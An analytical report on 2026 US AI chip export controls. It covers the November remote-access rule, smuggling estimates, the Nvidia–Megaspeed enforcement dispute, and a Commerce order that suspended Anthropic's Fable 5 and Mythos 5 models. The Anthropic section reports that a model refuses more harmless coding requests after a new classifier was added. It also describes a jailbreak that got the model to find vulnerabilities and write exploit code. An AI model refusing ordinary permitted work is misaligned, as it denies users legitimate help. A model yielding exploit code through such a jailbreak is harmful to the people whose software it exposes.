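Malaysia has attracted more than $34 billion of data-centre investment, mostly from American and Chinese companies, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Parekh. ByteDance is the main customer for about $2.5 billion of hardware at the provider Aolani Cloud, and reportedly accounts for nearly 70 percent of the business of another provider, DayOne. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that rented and smuggled chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

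Parekh argues that two administrations knew about these rentals and left them legal, so critics are wrong to treat them like smuggling. This broadly matches the law as companies understood it. But the November rule contains what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments, so providers that relied on the old understanding may still have to defend it.

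By 2026 the policy oddly placed conditions on licensed sales of H200s to Chinese buyers that did not apply when a Chinese company rented faster B300s in Malaysia. The H200 buyer had to screen its remote customers, and the exporter had to give BIS a list of those in China.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

Officials were already working on a replacement for the Diffusion Rule before the scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described a cut-down version that industry might see as soon as September. The stated purpose of the rule that took effect on November 19 is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, according to the text in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

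Its main provision applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has *knowledge* that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by avoiding obvious questions.

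Compute is significant above 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance), whether it is in a single data centre or spread across several *linked data centres*. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If linked sites were counted separately, an operator could split one large cluster among several buildings and keep each below the limit. The firm suggests that operators with many sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

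The control also applies to chips after their first sale. If a data centre bought B300s for European customers and later wants to rent them to a Chinese company above the limit, the change of use can require a licence. Suppliers also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign product. US law normally disregards small amounts of American content in foreign goods, but the November rule does not.

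A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, whoever the final customer is. The rule describes these countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent, are exempt if the supplier files reports. Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports are due monthly. The exemption covers only the licence for the five countries, so an American cloud company that wants to supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to ByteDance from Malaysia still comes under the worldwide provision.

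Data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, or they will "face future export restrictions". This penalty relies on data centres' regular need for new chips. The 90 days end on February 17, 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Goods already on their way on November 19 can arrive until December 21 if they meet certain conditions.

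Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. ByteDance, for example, needs a lot of computing to choose videos for TikTok users. But chips used to recommend videos can also train a language model, so officials will need usage records to tell whether a customer is staying within the exemption.

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their chips made abroad. Factories must already presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips. They now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. The rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control category for model weights. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and additions to the Entity List.

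### What 12,000,000 TPP buys

An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre can provide Chinese companies with up to 757 H200s without crossing the 12,000,000 limit. The table compares this with the two limits in the Diffusion Rule, in whole chips.

| Limit | TPP | H200s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, quota for a Tier 2 country | 790,000,000 | 49,898 | 21,944 |
| Diffusion Rule, small orders per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,699 | 747 |
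| November 2026, compute for Chinese companies at one site or linked sites | 12,000,000 | 757 | 333 |

The new limit is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule treated as a small order, but it still allows substantial model training. DeepSeek reported that the full training of V3, its main model of late 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H200s. That would take about five months on 757 chips. Leading developers now use far larger clusters, so the limit would put a company well behind the frontier.

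It is less of an obstacle to running finished models, because separate chips can handle different users' requests. A Chinese company might rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected providers and serve its customers from all of them. If it connected the sites to train a single model, the sites could count as linked. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train more of their models in China and run them overseas.

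### SemiAnalysis's estimates

The most widely repeated estimate of how many restricted chips have reached China comes from *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), an article SemiAnalysis published on November 12. It puts the amount at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips, based on the firm's Accelerator Model, a commercial database that tracks the production and destination of AI chips. This would equal roughly a million H200s if each uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The number would be smaller if many of the chips were newer Blackwells, which use more power each.

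The figure covers chips that are physically in China, not the ones Chinese companies rent elsewhere. *No Red Flags*, published on December 4 by the firm's Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), repeated the figure and added evidence from trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. The article gives an innocent explanation for much of this gap. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first ships them, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia is missing from Taiwan's figure. The customs category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

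Price is a more useful clue to what the servers contain. Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which is far too high for ordinary servers but fits ones with eight advanced AI chips. The average rose sharply in 2026, when they put the total value at about $11 billion or more. The trade data are good evidence that AI servers reach China through Southeast Asia, but customs records do not identify the chips inside. The total of 1.5 gigawatts still depends on the firm's private data and model, which outsiders cannot check.

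The figure of $12.58 billion for AI cloud business that suppliers or customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule also comes from SemiAnalysis. AIAIAI.FYI attributes it to the December 4 article and lists no other source. The total includes both delayed and cancelled contracts, and the delayed ones may resume once the provider gets a licence or finds another tenant, so it is better evidence of early disruption than of permanent losses.

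### Objections to the November rule

Host countries and local cloud companies bear much of the burden. Nvidia has told the companies that build its servers to stop shipping them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to a Chosun Biz report cited by Nanos and colleagues, and banks have paused loans for related projects. Some sellers go further than the law requires and now refuse to supply cloud companies if any of the capacity will go to Chinese renters, according to a CNBC report cited in Stan (2026), *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. The rule allows up to 12,000,000 TPP without a licence, and Nvidia had objected only to customers that rented more than half their chips to Chinese companies.

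Defenders of the rule can reply that other customers want the chips, as the small fall in B300 rental prices suggests. This demand helps a Malaysian provider that finds a new tenant for its site, but it doesn't help Malaysia if the provider sells its servers to a buyer who moves them to Texas. Stan reports that owners have already put thousands of B300s up for sale.

Another complaint concerns the choice of countries, which Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises along with doubts about enforcement capacity and compliance costs. The Gulf states already needed licences, so their omission is not favouritism. Trade data and criminal cases give officials reasons to worry about Southeast Asia. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain, since the published evidence of diversion concerns Asian routes. The list matters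 less for remote access than it seems, because a data centre in Japan or Norway comes under the same 12,000,000 TPP limit as one in Malaysia.

The exemption for American buyers favours companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. They can equip a data centre in Johor with B300s for their own use while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. The security argument is that American officials can more easily inspect an American company's records and punish its managers. But a company's nationality doesn't guarantee that it can be trusted. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with smuggling AI servers to China, and he denies the charge. The exemption may also weaken the effort to spread American technology, since governments that want AI under local control now have more reason to consider Chinese suppliers.

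Enforcement depends heavily on identifying customers. A Chinese developer could rent through a front company in a third country, and a supplier in California may know little about the tenants of a data centre in Jakarta. The reaction of banks and server makers suggests that the rule can work without inspecting every site, because few companies want to risk losing their supply of Nvidia chips. That pressure is weaker for a small provider that already has its chips and doesn't plan to buy more. There is also a gap in the United States, where Chinese companies may lawfully build data centres and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out.

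Four days before BIS announced the rule, Patel and colleagues criticised bills like Lawler's for giving up the benefits of letting Chinese laboratories rent chips outside China, a criticism that also applies to the rule. They argued that American companies profit from these rentals, and that the United States can monitor the work and cut off access almost at once. Renting also gives China slightly less reason to use its own chips, and American startups benefit from the open models and software that Chinese developers produce. Just Security recommended renting over selling for a similar reason. Patel and colleagues still support some restrictions, and think rules like the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule make the most sense.

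The advantage of monitoring was partly theoretical, since the provider often belonged to neither country and had no general duty to report its customers' work to Washington. The United States could cut off access, and the November rule does so, but it can no longer use the threat of a cutoff as leverage. If Chinese laboratories replace rented chips with smuggled ones, the rule will not reduce their compute, and the United States will lose revenue and any ability to monitor their work. If they cannot find replacements, the rule will slow them down, but China has threatened countermeasures that may harm other parts of US trade.

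## Enforcement against a national champion: Nvidia and Megaspeed

Chip export controls work only if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acts against buyers who break them, even when the seller is a national champion such as Nvidia. BIS is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a large Nvidia customer, has become the main test of whether BIS can enforce the controls from that position.

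BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and added it to the Entity List on November 23, 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The case became a national controversy that month because of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang. US officials suspect her of spying for China, which China denies. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12. Nvidia announced his return as president and chief executive on the day of the listing, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026).

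### What the American and Singaporean governments have documented

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the main official American account in a joint statement on November 16. Commerce opened its investigation after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company in Singapore and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, but the two departments did not say when.

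Nvidia may have known of the government's interest earlier. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that US authorities had sought records related to Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). If that request reached Nvidia at the time, the company had about six months' notice before it stopped selling to Megaspeed. A request for records is a good reason to check where a customer's servers are, even though it doesn't prove that the customer is smuggling.

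Singapore had started its own investigation in February 2025, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its police were looking for false declarations about server purchases. Companies under investigation had bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere. The police learned of the American interest only on June 24, 2025, the day of the BIS inspection. They interviewed Alice Huang that day and impounded her passport.

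To trace the servers, the police sought information about their American supplier, Super Micro, which gave them limited cooperation. Singapore asked US authorities for help on July 7, 2025, and repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times from September. By November 2026, the ministry said, it had received only "limited information or assistance". *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the two governments discussed the matter in Washington that week. The police had concluded in February that they lacked the evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly giving them inaccurate information about her role at Megaspeed, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

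American prosecutors may have had a legitimate reason to share little about Super Micro, because they were preparing a case against one of its founders, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, whom they charged in March 2026. *Chinese CEO charged by US for illegal Nvidia shipments held director role* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Justice Department announced an indictment on December 8 naming Liaw and Shuwei "Sam" Shao, the chairman of a Chinese electronics company. The indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert servers with Nvidia technology to China, a claim no court has yet tested.

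### Nvidia's contact with the investigators

In August 2025 Nvidia contacted the BIS investigators directly. A Commerce official told Reuters that the company asked to meet one of them and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had approved the communication, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a fuller New York Times account, also from unnamed officials. According to the Times, Teter emailed the agents, who declined a meeting and forwarded his emails to Kessler, and Kessler told them to keep following procedure strictly. Some officials thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

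Teter confirms that he made contact. According to *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026), he said in testimony that Congress released on December 7 that he had learned that the Singaporean authorities had questioned Alice Huang, and wanted to find out what was happening and whether Nvidia could provide information. Whether Kessler gave permission remains in dispute. A Commerce official told Newsweek that Kessler had not explicitly authorised the contact beforehand. Both accounts could be honest if Kessler had told Nvidia in general terms that it could talk to his staff. Nvidia says that it routinely consults the department to answer questions and ask for guidance, and a BIS spokesperson says that the bureau "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book".

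If the Times account is right, the Justice Department requested the pause, not Kessler or Nvidia, which weakens the charge that Nvidia had the investigation stopped. But the Justice Department may have stepped in because it feared that the contact had tainted the case. If so, Nvidia's emails would have changed who ran the investigation, whatever Teter intended. The joint statement does not settle this, because it places the transfer after the June inspection and omits the August contact. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), which labels claims by their evidence, still classes the pause as an allegation.

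### The delay in listing Megaspeed

Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 did not bind other suppliers. For 17 months after the inspection, they could still sell Megaspeed servers, parts and chips that did not otherwise need a licence. BIS then added Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for all goods under US export law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The listing binds every supplier of such goods.

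BIS did not have to prove smuggling to list Megaspeed. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but contains no finding that any took place. Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, told Newsweek that the bureau should have listed the company when the investigation began. That might have been too early, since a listing would have alerted Megaspeed before agents could inspect its servers or collect records. That reason for waiting mostly disappeared once the agents visited.

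Pressure to act came from Congress as well as from other departments. On October 13, 2025, Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Intelligence Committee, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate Megaspeed's ownership and its ties to American chip companies. According to his press release, *Senator Cotton Requests Investigation into Megaspeed for Skirting U.S. Export Laws* (swark.today, 2025), Megaspeed was a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government, and had received billions of dollars' worth of American chips. Commerce had already been investigating for about a year when Cotton made his request.

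Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that departments including his own, State and Defense pressed Commerce for a listing. Under BIS regulations, the End-User Review Committee decides, and its members are Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. A majority can add a company, so the three departments could in principle have outvoted the other two. But Commerce chairs the committee, and the 30-day deadline for a vote starts only when the chair circulates a proposal. Bessent's complaint that "Commerce has the pen" would make sense if Commerce never circulated a proposal, or if the Treasury had no vote.

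President Trump partly conceded the point on November 16, saying Lutnick "might have delayed it". A White House official later told Newsweek that Trump had complete confidence in Lutnick. In their joint statement, also dated November 16, the Commerce and Justice departments credited the investigation to "the excellent work" of Lutnick's department and did not mention the dispute over the list.

BIS also had a faster tool, an individual notice known as an *"is informed" letter*, but Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) points out that this helps Huang's defence and makes Lutnick's position harder, because the government had suspected Megaspeed since 2024. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, has demanded a list of every such letter BIS has sent since January 2025.

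Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. Eleven days before the listing, its Singaporean director said the company had hired an American law firm to review its compliance and make an inventory of its chips (Cheong 2026, *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*). A reliable inventory would be useful evidence because investigators could compare the serial numbers with Nvidia's and Super Micro's sales records. It would be more convincing if officials could also inspect the machines.

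### What Huang told Congress

Congressional inquiries began before the scandal broke. On November 4, the Republican chairmen of three House committees asked Huang to a closed briefing on the risk to national security. On November 12, the leading Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees began investigating the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. A week later, two House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, asked Lutnick whether Nvidia had received confidential information about the investigation, and when and why the case had moved to the Justice Department.

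Two House committees interviewed Huang behind closed doors for 11 hours on December 1. In his prepared statement, he said he believed Nvidia had complied with all export control laws and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. According to Meeks, by the end of the day Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there. Meeks's summary does not connect those chips to Megaspeed, so the admission contradicts Huang's earlier general denials of diversion more clearly than it contradicts his statement about Megaspeed.

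The committee's Republicans reported that Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from them, what checks it had made on Megaspeed or why it had stopped selling to it. The head of a very large company could plausibly not know such details, but somebody at Nvidia decided to block Megaspeed, and Nvidia's records should show why. Those records matter more than Huang's memory because Nvidia's liability would depend partly on what it knew about the risk of diversion. After reading Teter's testimony, the Republican chairmen of the Foreign Affairs and China committees said there were "real questions" about whether Nvidia had basic systems for complying with export controls.

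### How much smuggling there is, and how much reaches court

The Commerce and Justice departments say that under the Trump administration prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations into the smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. In Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. In a much larger case, brought in March 2026 against Liaw and two others, prosecutors alleged that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, many of them for customers in China, and that the conspirators set up dummy servers to fool auditors. If that is true, an inspector who counts machines in a data centre can easily miss a diversion.

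The departments also claim an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties over the Biden administration, but they don't explain what they compared. The figure is unlikely to refer to total penalties, because BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023 for sales to Huawei, and an eighteen-fold increase in the total would therefore be at least $5.4 billion.

Researchers have estimated the hidden trade in several ways:

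- **Reported cases and market evidence.** Grunewald and Fist, in a 2025 report for CNAS, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to infer the total from the part of the trade that comes to light.
- **Contracts and interviews.** The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the deals to estimate that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the H20 restriction of April 2025. At $60,000 per chip, including its share of a server, that would be about 17,000 chips. This is a minimum, since it counts only the sales that reporters could trace.
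- **Production and shipping data.** SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts, or roughly a million H200s, comes from its private model of where chips go.

The first two estimates cover particular periods, while SemiAnalysis estimates the total accumulated in China. Even so, smuggling a million chips at the CNAS median rate would take about seven years. Either smuggling has grown greatly since 2024 or at least one of the estimates is far off. The value of servers reaching China from Southeast Asia rose sharply in 2026, which suggests that growth in smuggling explains at least part of the difference.

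This suggests that prosecutors are catching large operations but probably not most of the trade. The known cases concern resellers, middlemen and a server maker's staff. Prosecutors have not charged Nvidia, and smuggling by its customers' customers would not by itself show that the company had broken the law.

### Staff, money and the trade truce

BIS is a small agency for this work. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal year 2025. For 2026, the administration asked for $303 million and Congress provided about $235 million, less than Nvidia now takes in as revenue in five hours. The bureau has had only about a dozen officers posted abroad to inspect foreign buyers, and CNAS reported in 2025 that just one covered Southeast Asia and Australia. These officers also check buyers of aircraft parts, machine tools and other controlled goods. In August 2025, the month Nvidia contacted the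 Megaspeed investigators, Reuters reported that turmoil at BIS had left thousands of licence applications waiting.

Enforcement also faced political limits that more money would not have removed. After the trade truce with China in October 2025, the administration reportedly paused additions to the Entity List. In December, the Financial Times reported that officials had decided against major new export controls on China to protect the truce. A pause on additions can delay a listing no matter how strong the evidence is, even if no American company has asked for a delay. The pause is also consistent with Lutnick's reported warning about a trade war.

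The truce does not explain why BIS took no action against Megaspeed between the June 2025 inspection and October. Megaspeed is also Singaporean, so listing it should have provoked Beijing less than listing a Chinese company, unless officials expected China to defend the customers receiving the chips.

### Nvidia's and AMD's lobbying

Chip companies have lobbied openly against new controls. Nvidia and AMD belong to the Semiconductor Industry Association, which in January 2025 criticised the AI Diffusion Rule as rushed and written without meaningful advice from industry. Congress left the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia had opposed, out of the defence act it passed in December 2025.

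The dispute over tracking chips bears more directly on smuggling. In May 2025 Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to include a way to verify their location. If such a system worked, BIS could detect without sending an officer that a server sold to Malaysia was running in Shanghai. In August Nvidia published an article by its chief security officer opposing "kill switches" and "backdoors" in chips because hackers could exploit them and customers would stop trusting American technology. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia days earlier over alleged backdoors in the H20, so the company had reason to worry about losing sales.

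The objection is strong against a switch that disables a chip remotely, but weaker against a location check, which needs no power to control the chip. Nvidia later built optional software that lets data-centre operators verify the location of their own chips. The software helps honest operators find stolen equipment, but smugglers will not install it.

### Capture, coordination or lack of capacity

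Three explanations for the handling of Megaspeed predict different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence it predicts | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory capture | Nvidia sought to prevent or delay action, officials held back to protect it, and BIS acted faster on similar evidence when no favoured company was involved | Nvidia contacted the investigators, and Bessent says Commerce resisted a listing. Teter testified that he did not believe he had encouraged or discouraged one |
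| Lawful coordination between agencies | A dated request from the Justice Department, with reasons tied to the criminal case, followed by charges | The Justice Department leads the case, and a related indictment followed. Its request to Commerce is not public |
| Lack of capacity | Similar delays in cases with no link to Nvidia, and investigators who lacked the staff to gather evidence | BIS has few inspectors abroad, but had inspected Megaspeed 17 months before it acted |

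Coordination is a good explanation for the transfer of the case, since only the Justice Department can prosecute, but a much weaker one for the delay in listing. Prosecutors sometimes ask other agencies to hold off so that suspects don't learn of an investigation, but Megaspeed had known about this one since June 2025. BIS also listed the company 15 days before the December indictment, so an unfinished criminal case did not prevent a listing.

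A staff shortage can explain why suspicions from 2024 did not lead to an inspection until mid-2025. It does not explain well what followed, because three other departments were reportedly pressing for a listing and BIS completed one ten days after Bessent complained in public.

Senior officials therefore most likely chose to delay, but that is not necessarily capture. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, critics would have to show that Nvidia tried to cause the delay and succeeded. Nvidia had a possible motive, because an official finding that a major customer posed a risk of diversion would have strengthened the case for the controls it was lobbying against. The listing itself would have had little effect on Nvidia's sales, since it had already stopped selling to Megaspeed. So far the only public evidence of an attempt is Teter's contact with the investigators, which he explains differently.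 If officials waited to protect the trade truce, that would not amount to capture, even though Nvidia also liked the policy.

BIS's handling of other companies could help separate these motives. The truce is the better explanation if BIS also delayed listing companies suspected of diverting goods that Nvidia does not make, but the case for capture becomes much stronger if it delayed only where Nvidia was involved. The review committee's records would show whether Commerce ever circulated a proposal to list Megaspeed, and the Justice Department's request would show what the department asked Commerce to stop doing. Lutnick is due to answer questions about the delay before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17.

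## When export controls fall on a country's own AI models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent the American AI developer Anthropic an "is informed" letter and gave it 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide for 18 days.

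*US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that the order was the first export control on specific AI models. Chip controls are supposed to protect the lead of companies like Anthropic, but this order took Anthropic's best products away from all its customers.

### Deemed exports and model weights

US export rules cover technical information as well as goods. A company can export a chip design by emailing it abroad. It also makes an export, called a *deemed export*, when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the law treats this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a chip company in California that shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer on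 a work visa has legally exported the design to India, and may need a licence. If the engineer becomes a permanent resident of the United States, the restriction no longer applies to her.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that export control law fits a model's weights best. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run a copy of the model. The US Bureau of Industry and Security created the first control on weights in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, that were trained with more than 10^26 operations. That much training takes about a month on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of peak 16-bit speed.

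The control exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models less powerful than the best open ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Companies based in the United States or certain allied countries could also send weights abroad without a licence, except to countries under arms embargoes.

Officials never enforced the control on model weights, because BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule two days before its main compliance date. GAO, Congress's auditor, gives that date as May 15, 2025. The rule's text was still in the regulations in mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid-year update* (2026). Morrison Foerster reports that BIS deleted the weights control only in the November 2026 rule on remote access. So in June 2026 the government still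 had a control written for AI models but had promised not to use it.

That control would not have applied to Fable's ordinary users anyway, because the weights stay on the company's servers, but it could have affected foreign employees who handle them. Rozenshtein warns that such a restriction might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix a model's safety problems and would make it harder to recruit foreign talent.

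### Whether using a model is an export

To apply export controls to ordinary users, the government has to treat something other than the model's weights as the export, such as the model's answers. Export rules define technology as information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so a model's explanation of how to build an export-controlled hacking tool might count as technology. But officials would then have to name the tools, and the Anthropic letter identified none, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

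The case for treating access itself as an export is weaker, because it conflicts with the advice on remote computing that BIS gave in 2009 and repeated in 2011 and 2014. A person who sends Fable a question sees the answer, but not the weights or the code. Commerce's best reply is that answers alone let a rival copy a model by distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to reconstructing source code from *object code*, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can do this with a lot of work, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports.

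The House of Representatives has also passed Lawler's bill on remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked this power. The vote isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency already claims. The November rule avoids much of the problem because it controls chips going into a data centre, so the licence still covers a delivery of hardware.

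### The order of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, had more safeguards than Mythos, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable and had approved its release, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

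The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a licence to supply either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying it.

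Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, a power it had apparently never used. The export regulations also let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick gave that risk as his reason, but this power concerns particular countries, and the order applied to every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern a factual basis, but calls the order's worldwide reach unprecedented. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

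The immediate cause was a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had prompted Fable to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made Fable usable as a cyber weapon. Rozenshtein reports that, according to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

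Anthropic described a much smaller problem. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, on the single exploit and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but other researchers could check it if they had the prompts.

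Tech Policy Press' *Did the US government just set an AI export precedent* mentions a single-source report that officials worried because a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. If so, Fable's safeguards may not have been the only reason for the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He said that assessing models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body elsewhere in Commerce.

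### Who lost access, and what Anthropic promised

Americans lost access to both models along with everyone else, although the order did not forbid them to use either one. Customers who used the models through other companies' cloud platforms lost access too. Some businesses had built Fable into their daily work and had to stop in the middle of tasks. Cybersecurity defenders lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers could, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

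On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. The exemption covered more than a hundred companies and some government agencies, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the whole order on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

In his letter of withdrawal, Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. Anthropic's own list is more specific:

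- It will give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- It will tell the government promptly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the fixes for testing.
- It will provide staff and compute for joint research.
- It will help to develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

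Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. But the classifier makes Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

Neither Lutnick's summary nor Anthropic's list sets deadlines or penalties, but Commerce can send another letter at any time. An executive order of June 2 had already told agencies to create a voluntary system in which developers share models with the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part. The system is less voluntary if a company that stays out can lose its foreign customers.

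The government also kept informal control over access to models after the order ended. On June 30 Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos, but said it was still coordinating with the government on expanding access to more American and foreign partners. OpenAI received no such order, but it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he favoured extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

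### The dispute with the Pentagon

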